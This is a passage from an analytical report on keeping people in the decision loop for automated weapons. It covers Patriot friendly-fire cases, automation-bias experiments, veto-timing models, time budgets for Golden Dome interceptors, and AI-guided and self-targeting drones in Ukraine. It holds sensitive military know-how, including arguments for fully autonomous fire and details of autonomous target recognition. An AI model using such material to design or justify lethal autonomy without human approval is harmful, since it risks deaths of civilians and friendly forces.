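The Army tested the centre together with new software. Hawley's team, which took part, found that the crews had completed their training sessions without reaching the required standard, and that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common. Official evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army provided. By 2017, instructors were teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications and using scenarios based on the 2003 shootings. But training was not much longer, and crews still made the old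 errors when a test departed from its script.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of dividing decisions between a person and a computer, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5, it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. From level 7 upwards, it acts first, and the levels differ in whether and when it tells anyone.

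Patriot's semi-automatic mode is level 5 and its automatic mode is level 6. How much the two differ in practice depends on how long the operator has to veto. In Sheridan and Verplank's wording, the computer at level 6 informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. In a later version of the scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the person has only a restricted time to veto. If that time is very short, level 6 is hard to distinguish from level 7, where the machine acts first and informs people afterward.

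The scale also treats an approval as more protective than a veto, which is true only if the supervisor checks the machine's proposal. Two well-known human weaknesses can make that check unreliable. The first is that people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump and found that they missed more after the first half hour. The second is automation bias, which can lead even a fully alert person to discount contrary evidence they have seen.

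Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and four cases in which such systems destroyed friendly or civilian aircraft. They describe how automation makes both weaknesses worse. It can leave operators with too little to do, so that their attention drifts, and then with far too much when something goes wrong. They also contrast Patriot with the shooting down of Iran Air 655, where the crew disregarded correct data from their equipment. An operator has to know when to trust the machine, rather than always obey or always distrust it.

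### Experiments on supervisors

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers carried out flight tasks in a simulator while an automatic monitor checked the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught 82% of the monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. People therefore seem to supervise a machine less attentively when it behaves consistently, which is a problem for engineers trying to make weapons dependable.

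Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect in 1999 with students in a simpler flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

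A 2007 study of missile retargeting by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain is the closest of these experiments to a weapons crew's work. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise missiles already in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. Each participant handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and grasp of the situation fell markedly. Cummings and Guerlain proposed as a rule of thumb that performance declines once a supervisor is busy more than about 70% of the time. Their study measured workload, so it explains why a crew might miss an error during a mass raid, but it doesn't explain the Tornado shootdown, when the crew faced one icon.

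In a 2002 study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, twelve participants each controlled one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. The computer's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the others. Management by consent had clear advantages over both alternatives. The result supports keeping human approval, but the study was small, and one operator might have to handle far more than four drones in a large attack.

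Requiring a person's consent before a system acts can also fail. In 2001, Olson and Sarter gave 30 Boeing 757 pilots eight simulated descents in which an air traffic control instruction, or the way the aircraft's automation carried it out, conflicted with the pilots' goals. The pilots could refuse the proposed action, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially when they were short of time or the automation did more than they expected. These experienced pilots had a working approval step, as did the crew that fired at the Tornado.

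Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a brief introduction to an AI system could make an operator's judgement worse. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the pattern may not hold for trained crews.

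*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is a newer survey of the same size, also covering nine countries. It measured opinions about military AI, not how well people check it. In every country, support fell as automation increased and was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. Respondents evidently want a person involved, but Olson and Sarter's pilots show that this involvement can guarantee little.

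### How often a veto would arrive in time

A veto works only if the supervisor notices the error and then acts before the window closes. The chance that it stops a wrong shot is therefore

*chance of noticing the error × chance of reacting within the window*

The following example is illustrative, and its figures don't come from any weapon. Suppose that a supervisor who has noticed an error takes a median of 6 seconds to veto it. Reaction times usually have a long tail, with a few that are much slower than the rest, so suppose that they follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5 (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time). About two-thirds of reactions then take between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds. The share of intended vetoes that arrive within a window of *w* seconds is

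*Φ((ln w − ln 6) / 0.5)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 85% for a 10-second window and 21% for a 4-second one. The table combines these shares with a supervisor who notices 30% of errors and with one who notices 80%.

| Window | Vetoes that arrive in time | Wrong shots stopped if the supervisor notices 30% | Wrong shots stopped if the supervisor notices 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
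| 4 seconds | 21% | 6% | 17% |
| 10 seconds | 85% | 25% | 68% |
| 60 seconds | almost 100% | 30% | 80% |

Giving the inattentive supervisor a minute instead of 10 seconds raises the share of wrong shots stopped from 25% to only 30%. Better attention at 10 seconds raises it to 68%. At 4 seconds, even the attentive supervisor stops only about one wrong shot in six. Inattention is therefore the main obstacle except in very short windows, where speed matters more. If the British figure of one minute is right, inattention was also the main obstacle in the Tornado case.

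The same numbers show why armed forces stop requiring an operator to approve each shot. If operators take as long to approve a shot as to veto one, 15% of approvals for shots at real missiles would come too late with a 10-second window, and 79% would with a 4-second window. A commander who expects many real missiles and few friendly aircraft will choose the automatic mode. In Iraq, there were few real missiles and many friendly aircraft.

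The model leaves out some important features of real crews. It treats noticing as independent of time, although a supervisor with longer to look will usually notice more. It also assumes that one person decides alone, whereas an operator may have to ask a superior. In Iran on 8 January 2020, for example, a Russian-made Tor air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts report, from Iranian accounts, that the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data and tried to get authorisation from a superior. Jamming or heavy radio traffic blocked the request, and he fired without authorisation. It is unclear whether the unit was in manual or automatic mode.

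### Which remedies would help

Training is the most common proposal, and crews clearly had too little of it in 2003. Hawley wants operators to practice difficult cases at length so they learn when Patriot is likely to be wrong, and he wants units to be as constantly wary as crews on nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. But he recognizes that instructors can't rehearse every unusual situation, that unusual situations are the ones that need a person, and that the Army moves soldiers to other jobs before they become experts. Bode and Watts also consider stringent training necessary but not sufficient.

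Alternating control between person and machine has some experimental support. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy repeated the engine-monitoring task but gave some participants ten minutes of manual control halfway through. Those participants then caught significantly more of the automation's failures than participants who had only watched. A Patriot crew couldn't take over classification during a raid, but during its many quiet hours it could classify passing aircraft by hand and compare its answers with the computer's. The experiment covered only three half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a long deployment.

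Patriot could stay in semi-automatic mode by default, with automatic mode reserved for threats that leave no time for human approval. The Army was close to this arrangement on the night White died, when the batteries were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. The safeguard failed because it relied on the computer to identify ballistic missiles. Splitting the modes by type of threat doesn't protect an aircraft that the computer mistakes for a missile. Splitting them by circumstance is more promising. Commanders could allow automatic fire during a confirmed missile attack, or in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, and require approval otherwise. The Defense Science Board's proposal for safe corridors for returning aircraft follows similar reasoning.

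The standby arrangement shows that an order to release a weapon should not sound like an order to prepare it. A legal minimum review time, which some policy groups have proposed, would help only where supervisors have information that could change their minds. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had no working IFF reply and a poor link to headquarters, so they would have spent part of any extra time looking at the same icon, although simply waiting would probably have corrected it.

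Hawley still accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive at once than operators can deal with one by one. He warns that a crew can also lose in that situation if it trusts the machine too little and insists on checking each shot.

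## Hypersonic missiles and mass raids

Golden Dome is a planned American defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles aimed at the United States. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, originally as "Iron Dome for America". It would combine satellites that track missiles worldwide, interceptors on the ground and in orbit, and a network that matches interceptors to targets. The Pentagon estimates that it will cost $185 billion (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*).

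Much of Golden Dome doesn't exist yet. Twelve companies are developing prototype orbital interceptors, which the Space Force wants to demonstrate by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). The Pentagon will decide whether to buy them only after further tests. The program is therefore evidence of what the physics requires and what planners intend, but not yet of how its crews behave.

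The planners want much more automation. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes a participant at an industry briefing as saying, "There's a quantity challenge and then there's a time challenge." A fast or manoeuvring missile leaves less time for each decision, and a large raid increases the number of decisions.

### How much time a glider leaves

Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound. The warheads of long-range ballistic missiles have flown that fast for decades, so defenders worry about more than speed in newer weapons. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates from it, then glides through the upper atmosphere, using lift to steer.

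A glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so it stays below a ground radar's horizon for longer. Assuming straight lines of sight, a glider 40 km up comes over the horizon about 710 km from the radar, and a warhead 500 km up does so at about 2,400 km. If both cover 3 km of ground each second, the radar gives about four minutes' warning of the glider and more than thirteen minutes' warning of the warhead.

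Steering also makes the glider's path hard to predict. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its warhead's path, so a computer can work out the impact point. A glider that turns with half the acceleration of gravity is about 9 km off its original line after one minute and nearly 100 km off after 200 seconds. Defenders may not know which city is the target until late in the flight. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the software that guides the interceptor than for the officer who approves the shot, because the officer only has to know that the object is hostile and within reach.

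Satellites can provide much earlier warning because they view the target from above. Their infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket at launch and then the fainter heat of the glider. A satellite in low orbit soon loses sight of the target, so each one has to pass the track to the next.

In an illustrative case, a defence must hit a glider flying at 3 km per second while it is still at least 60 km away, and tracking and the interceptor's flight take 70 seconds.

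| First detection | Distance | Time until the last useful interception | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short-range radar | 200 km | 47 seconds | none |
| A powerful ground radar, at the horizon | 710 km | 217 seconds | 147 seconds |
| Satellites | 2,000 km | 647 seconds | 577 seconds |

With satellites, an officer has more than nine minutes to decide. If the satellite track is too rough to aim an interceptor, the officer can still decide while waiting for a radar to pick up the glider. Even the powerful ground radar gives the officer more time than a warship's crew has against a slow sea-skimming missile. A single glider leaves too little time for human approval only when the defence detects it late.

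### Interception while the engines burn

A ballistic missile's boost phase lasts from launch until its engines stop. This is a good time to intercept it, because its exhaust is bright and it has usually not yet released its warheads or decoys, but the defence also has the least time to decide. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the boost phase of current intercontinental missiles at three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Its final descent takes less than a minute, but by then the defence has had half an hour to track it, whereas in the boost phase the defence has no earlier tracking to use.

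The study covers two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner. Satellites need 30 to 45 seconds to detect the launch with confidence. Computers then need 15 to 20 seconds to estimate the missile's direction and work out where to send an interceptor. An orbiting interceptor could reach a missile about 1,000 km away in 220 seconds. By proportion, one 500 km away would need about 110 seconds.

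| Seconds | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest useful interception, after launch | 285 | 165 |
| Earliest possible firing, after launch | 65 | 45 |
| Left for the decision and the interceptor's flight | 220 | 120 |
| Flight of an interceptor 500 km away | 110 | 110 |
| Left for a person | 110 | 10 |

The ten seconds in the last column is an optimistic estimate. The interceptor needs time to accelerate, so covering half the distance takes more than half the time. These deadlines also leave Alaska and the northernmost cities of the other states undefended. Protecting Alaska from the Hwasong-18 would require interception 20 seconds earlier, which would leave no time for a human decision.

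A defender can regain some time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. The study estimates how many the United States would need to allow 30 seconds for a decision.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
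| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

So many interceptors are needed because they orbit the Earth, and at any moment most of them are too far away to reach the missiles. Against ten solid-fuelled missiles, allowing half a minute for human judgement requires 20,000 extra interceptors. At the study's price of $8 billion to $13 billion for 400, these would cost $400 billion to $650 billion. Cheaper launches could cut such costs by a factor of ten or more, according to the study.

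Removing the human decision doesn't guarantee success either. The physicists also considered interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea. If a Hwasong-18 were launched from the north of the country towards Boston, even a fast interceptor fired with no decision time could not reach it in time from a safe position.

The attacker can also shorten the deadline. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, put the burn time of Russia's solid-fuelled Topol missile at 186 seconds. They cite the physicist Richard Garwin's 1990 suggestion that an adversary could build missiles that burn for 100 seconds by accepting a smaller payload. If the defence could fire no earlier than 45 seconds after launch, it would have 55 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight.

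Stein and colleagues compare defences that fire 45, 30 and 15 seconds after launch. The fastest would require a breakthrough in sensors and highly automated command, and would leave "functionally no decision time". They warn that it might attack peaceful space launches or small research rockets. Russia and China sent more than 80 rockets towards orbit in 2024, some with people on board, while no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile in war, so a system that shot at every suspicious launch in peacetime would almost certainly be shooting at rockets that posed no threat.

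During a nuclear attack, by contrast, waiting too long could do far more harm than a mistaken shot. The American Physical Society's study notes that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. But even a successful interception may leave the warhead intact, and it could then explode in China, Russia or Canada. Whoever authorises the shot, or writes the rule that authorises it, has to accept that risk as well.

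### More missiles than approvals

Large numbers can defeat an approval step even when each missile would leave enough time for a decision. Suppose that a defence has 60 seconds to decide on 24 missiles, and that two officers each need 10 seconds per approval. The number they can approve is

*officers × time available ÷ time per approval = 2 × 60 ÷ 10 = 12*

The other 12 missiles remain unapproved. If the interceptors wait for permission, half of the raid gets through unopposed.

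An officer could easily need ten seconds for each such decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which proposes a five-second minimum for lethal decisions, cites research on drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. An officer also has to check a track's speed and origin, which takes more time.

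Four officers could approve the interception of all 24 missiles if the software divided the work evenly among them, so the immediate obstacle to human approval in this example is a shortage of staff. Adding officers becomes impractical as raids grow, though. A raid of 240 missiles in the same minute would need 40 officers, who would have to avoid contradicting each other or mistakenly sending several interceptors at one target.

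The outcome also depends on the fixed 60-second deadline. Suppose instead that one missile appears every 2.5 seconds and that each stays within reach for some time afterwards. The two officers fall behind, but they approve firing at the last missile about 65 seconds after it appears, so they can handle the whole raid if they have at least that long to decide on each missile. The ground radar in the glider example allows more than twice that time. Earlier detection can therefore make up for a crew that is too small, as long as the attacker doesn't keep adding missiles.

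Some proposals would make the crew smaller. At a 2025 symposium, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton said that moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control could cut the number needed from a dozen to "two men in a can", Defense One reported. At six decisions a minute each, twelve people could make 72 if all of them could approve shots, while two could make 12. Many of the dozen probably do other work, so the comparison exaggerates the loss. Still, an armed force that cuts its crews to save personnel may later be unable to return to individual approvals in a large raid.

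### One approval for a whole raid

An officer could instead spend ten seconds authorising the defence against all 24 missiles at once. The software would then assign and launch the interceptors, and both officers would have 50 seconds left to look for mistakes.

This changes what the officer has to judge. Instead of deciding whether a particular object is a missile, as they would to approve one shot, the officer decides whether an attack is under way and whether the sky is clear enough to let the machine respond. After that, the officer can only veto individual shots. The machine carries out each engagement autonomously, even though a person authorised the defence as a whole.

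A large raid also gives the software more chances to be wrong. If it misidentifies one object in 100 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 24 objects is

*1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21%*

Errors are often correlated. In 2003, for example, two Patriot batteries made the same error about the F/A-18. If a fault affects every track, one careless approval could lead to many mistaken shots.

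Commanders can limit that risk by attaching conditions to the approval. It could cover only objects from a certain direction, above a certain speed or within a certain area, and expire after a minute. The software could also engage the clearest targets under the general approval and leave doubtful ones to the officers, who have time for up to 12 individual decisions in the first example. This depends on the software flagging uncertain identifications, and would not have saved the Tornado, which Patriot's computer showed as an incoming missile.

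### Iron Dome and the exchanges with Iran

Software can reduce the number of decisions, as it does in Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets. Its radar tracks each rocket and its computer predicts where the rocket will land, so the battery can ignore rockets heading for open ground and save its interceptors for the rest. If the software ruled out half of the 24 missiles in the example above, two officers would have time to approve the other 12 one by one.

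Accounts of Iron Dome usually describe soldiers supervising the launches, but public information doesn't establish how much the system does without them in a heavy barrage. Its method of predicting where a rocket will land is difficult to apply to hypersonic gliders, because a glider can change its landing point.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites a claimed success rate of about 80–90% for Iron Dome. It argues that neither this record nor the defence against Iran's ballistic missiles is evidence that Golden Dome would work. A defence that stops 90% of conventional rockets saves many lives, but letting through one in ten nuclear warheads would still be catastrophic.

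In June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days. Israel engaged them at different altitudes with Arrow and David's Sling interceptors, helped by American THAAD batteries and Aegis ships. The missiles took roughly ten minutes or more to arrive, which left time for a person to take part in the response to a single missile. Large volleys were harder to handle because software had to match many missiles with several types of interceptor.

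American Patriot crews had less time when Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar on 23 June. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail. Two officers splitting the 14 missiles between them, at ten seconds per approval, would need 70 seconds, so individual approval was at least arithmetically possible. Caine did not say whether the batteries were in semi-automatic or automatic mode. Even less is publicly known about how crews and software divided the work in the 2026 fighting with Iran.

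Israel has fully automated a related task, warning the public. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that a radar detection can set off an alert within seconds without human involvement because officials wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. They recommend similar preparation for Golden Dome. But a rule that is safe enough for alerts may not be safe enough for launching interceptors, because a false launch could destroy an aircraft or a rocket, while a false alert sends people to shelters for a few minutes.

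### What commanders and contractors have said

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, it can move towards "more and more automation" (quoted by Gopalaswamy and Dant). This approach fits the evidence on false targets, since almost no peacetime launch is an attack.

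Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and agree that a mass attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. They object that Guetlein's description leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated and which engagements the system must refuse. An adversary might also learn what makes the system more automatic and trigger the change deliberately.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wants a system that can identify a threat and "auto-select the right interceptor". "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). "Act first, ask later" is the headline's wording, but the article does interpret his remarks as describing defences that need no human involvement. Choosing an interceptor is still decision support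 if an officer orders the launch. Gainey also asked for more sensors, intelligence and people, which he considered more important than the automation.

Other officials have spoken mainly about the network that connects sensors to weapons:

- Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, wants to automate that network, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026).
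- Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, has called for a network that responds in milliseconds instead of relying on decisions at human speed, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.
- Major General Frank Lozano has described an early practical step. The Army would first define what operators do at each control terminal and launching station, and then identify the data behind those tasks, Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reported.

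The bluntest arguments for full autonomy come from people outside the chain of command. SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025) quotes Patrick Biltgen, a vice president at Booz Allen Hamilton, who said at a SpaceNews event that "the human is the weak point in the loop". He thought that some situations might require a "full auto mode", provided engineers had tested it properly. His company is one of the 12 developing space-based interceptors, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025) reports a similar view from Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, who says that massed and hypersonic attacks require command systems that decide without human input.

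The boost-phase figures support Biltgen and Porter on solid-fuelled missiles, but their case is weaker for a single glider or warheads coasting through space. "Golden Dome" covers all of these, but a requirement for one layer doesn't automatically apply to the others.

### Ways to keep a person in the decision

Better sensors are the most direct way to give an officer more time. In the glider example, satellites increase decision time from about two and a half minutes to more than nine. For boost-phase defence, according to the American Physical Society's study, more sensors and machine learning might allow faster estimates of a missile's path, though nobody has yet measured the gain.

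Designers choose whether a person gets the time saved by faster detection. Suppose the system can fire 15 seconds after launch instead of 45. The designers could give the extra 30 seconds to an officer, or they could let each interceptor fly longer so that fewer are needed in orbit. The second option saves money, so designers under pressure to cut costs have a reason to prefer it.

Another option is layered defence, in which other interceptors can attack the warheads as they coast through space if an officer takes too long to approve a boost-phase intercept. Over 20 minutes, two officers taking ten seconds each could in principle make 240 decisions, ten for every missile in a raid of 24. But this second chance helps little if the defence can't tell warheads from decoys. If each missile released one warhead and ten decoys, the officers would face 264 objects. The American Physical Society's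 physicists found that the United States had not solved the decoy problem and probably wouldn't within 15 years.

Commanders can also authorise fire in advance within a zone, such as the airspace above a launch area during a declared war. They can exclude known space centres and order civilian aircraft to leave. This keeps a person responsible for the circumstances in which the machine may fire and can prevent many mistakes. But a person no longer approves each engagement, so supporters of zones are proposing autonomous execution within limits set by people.

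Some delays come from limits on who can act, not from the speed of the weapon. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected them but nobody had the authority to act. Clearer authority would have helped, without more automation. If a Golden Dome officer had to telephone a superior before approving a shot, the call could use up all the time that better sensors had gained.

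For the boost phase, a much shorter review would require far fewer extra interceptors than the 30 seconds in the American Physical Society's estimates. The number of interceptors needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of their reach, so the increase from 16,000 to 36,000 implies that waiting 30 seconds reduces each interceptor's reach by about a third. Waiting five seconds would then reduce it by about an eighteenth and raise the number needed from 16,000 to roughly 18,000. ARI's proposal would not require a five-second review, but a Golden Dome designer could still choose to include one. In five seconds, an officer could do little more than recognise an expected space launch and stop the shot.

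## Attack and interceptor drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use machine-guided weapons every day. Between March and the end of September 2026, Ukrainian drone operators reported more than 3 million missions to strike enemy targets and nearly 500,000 to intercept aerial ones, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). The defence ministry's figures count missions, not hits. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who long promoted the drone programme, says drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas' *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

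People still fly most of these drones by remote control, watching video from the onboard camera. Software has begun to take over parts of the pilot's job, for somewhat different reasons in attack and defence.

### How terminal guidance finishes an attack

A drone's radio link is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy's jammers are close. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over this last stretch, after a person has chosen the target. Both sides now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A typical attack has four steps:

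1. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it.
2. The software finds the marked object again in each new camera image.
3. The pilot hands over control, and the software corrects the drone's course to keep heading for the object.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on, because the software needs only the camera.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near Borysivka, a Russian-held village close to the border. A Russian drone crew had apparently moved into some abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming broke their links and both drones crashed. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator checked the video against a digital map and confirmed the building, and Lipa flipped a switch to hand control to the drone. The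 Bumblebee lost contact as it neared the ground but still hit the outer wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

In this attack, two people still approved the building as the target before the software took over, but they could not call off the strike once the link failed. A drone that locks on from 500 m and flies at 25 m per second would take 20 seconds to arrive. If a civilian walks into view during that time and the link has already failed, nobody can stop the drone.

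Links can also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, gives the example of the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite, he says in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Target lock would therefore be useful even against an enemy with no jammers.

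Ukraine's defence ministry says the number of successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but doesn't give the starting number. In September it tested software from seven companies with Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving vehicle from more than 500 m away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies hit the target in at least two of three attempts, which was enough to be recommended for purchase, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). RBC-Ukraine does not list jamming or nearby civilian vehicles among the test conditions.

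The economic case for such software is strong. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says that its TFL-1 guidance module costs from $150, adds 10–20% to the price of a drone and makes it two to five times as likely to hit, Hindustan Times reports. The company sells the module, so these are a vendor's claims. But even a much smaller gain would justify the price, because the cost of each hit is

*price of the drone ÷ share of drones that hit*

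For example, if a $1,000 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $6,700. If adding the module doubles the hit rate, the cost per hit falls to about $3,800. The army would break even if the hit rate rose from 15% to just over 17%. A fivefold improvement is possible only where no more than one drone in five hits without the module, so that figure probably describes heavily jammed parts of the front.

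### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone with the same airframe, camera and computer can also run software that searches for a type of object, in which case nobody approves the particular target. The best evidence that armed forces have used such drones comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 km from the front.

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Ukraine. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and left the software to pick what to hit there, most likely propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

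The investigators found no antennas through which an operator could have controlled the drones, and air defence crews detected no radio signals from them. A drone can follow a preset route without a link, so this doesn't prove that the drones chose their own targets. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which gives a fuller version of the investigation, adds that a drone on a preset route would not need the Nvidia minicomputer that investigators found on board. But the drones also needed computing power to navigate, because they compared camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The code on the unencrypted computer is better evidence, because Ukrainian officials say it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

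These officials belong to one side in the war, but outsiders have confirmed part of their account. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia identified the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The evidence that Russia is testing self-targeting drones is therefore stronger than the evidence about the drone in this attack.

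The drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A drone on a preset route could have hit the same wall, so the deaths don't show that the software chose the wrong target, either. But recognition errors seem to be common. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said in December that Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)). People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software.

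Ukraine has also tested self-targeting weapons. Fedorov told the Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months, and that no civilians had died.

An older Ukrainian test, near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024, may have killed soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says ten quadcopters cut their links, searched for targets and attacked without human approval, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Operators later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", Tom's Hardware reports. The account comes from one industry figure, two years after the event, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and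 attack targets without human involvement. Zhluktenko says all the systems now deployed still have a person in the loop to a considerable degree.

### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

Ukraine's interceptor drones mainly target the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Usually, an operator locks the interceptor onto a Shahed, and the interceptor flies the rest of the way itself. RBC-Ukraine says this helps against jamming, bad weather and pilot error. A person still confirms each target when the interceptor locks on.

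A Ukrainian interceptor called Octopus may go further. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief describes it as designed to detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The essay gives no figures on how often crews use it that way, and in August the Times still described Zaporizhzhia's interceptors as piloted "for now". Octopus is therefore mainly evidence of what its designers intend.

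Like Phalanx, a gun turret can fire on its own or leave the decision to a soldier. There is less evidence of automatic fire in Ukraine. Oleksandr Yabchanka, a Ukrainian commander, prompted companies to develop a computerised, remote-controlled machine gun by publicly asking for one, according to an older New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Remote control moves the soldier away from the gun but leaves him in charge of the trigger, so it improves safety more than speed.

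Speed has become a bigger problem as Russia sends more jet-powered Shaheds. They fly at about 400 km/h, which leaves air defence crews less time to detect a drone, determine its direction and prepare to intercept it, according to the defence ministry, cited in UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026).

To illustrate how much time remains for approval, suppose a drone first appears 20 km before the last point where an interceptor can usefully hit it. Detection and computation take 30 seconds, and the interceptor flies for 90 seconds.

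| | Propeller drone at 180 km/h | Jet drone at 400 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 20 km | 400 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Detection, computation and interceptor flight | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Left for a person | 280 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Approvals by one person at 10 seconds each | 28 | 6 |

A minute is enough to approve an attack on one jet drone. If ten arrive together, one person can't approve an attack on each of them in time, though two people could. The immediate problem is again a shortage of people, which gets worse as drones become faster.

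Speed is a better reason for letting software steer the interceptor. If the video reaches a pilot a fifth of a second late, a jet drone has already moved 22 m from where the pilot sees it. Software on the interceptor avoids that delay. It also frees the pilot, who would otherwise be busy for the whole 90-second flight. A person can still choose the target without losing either benefit.

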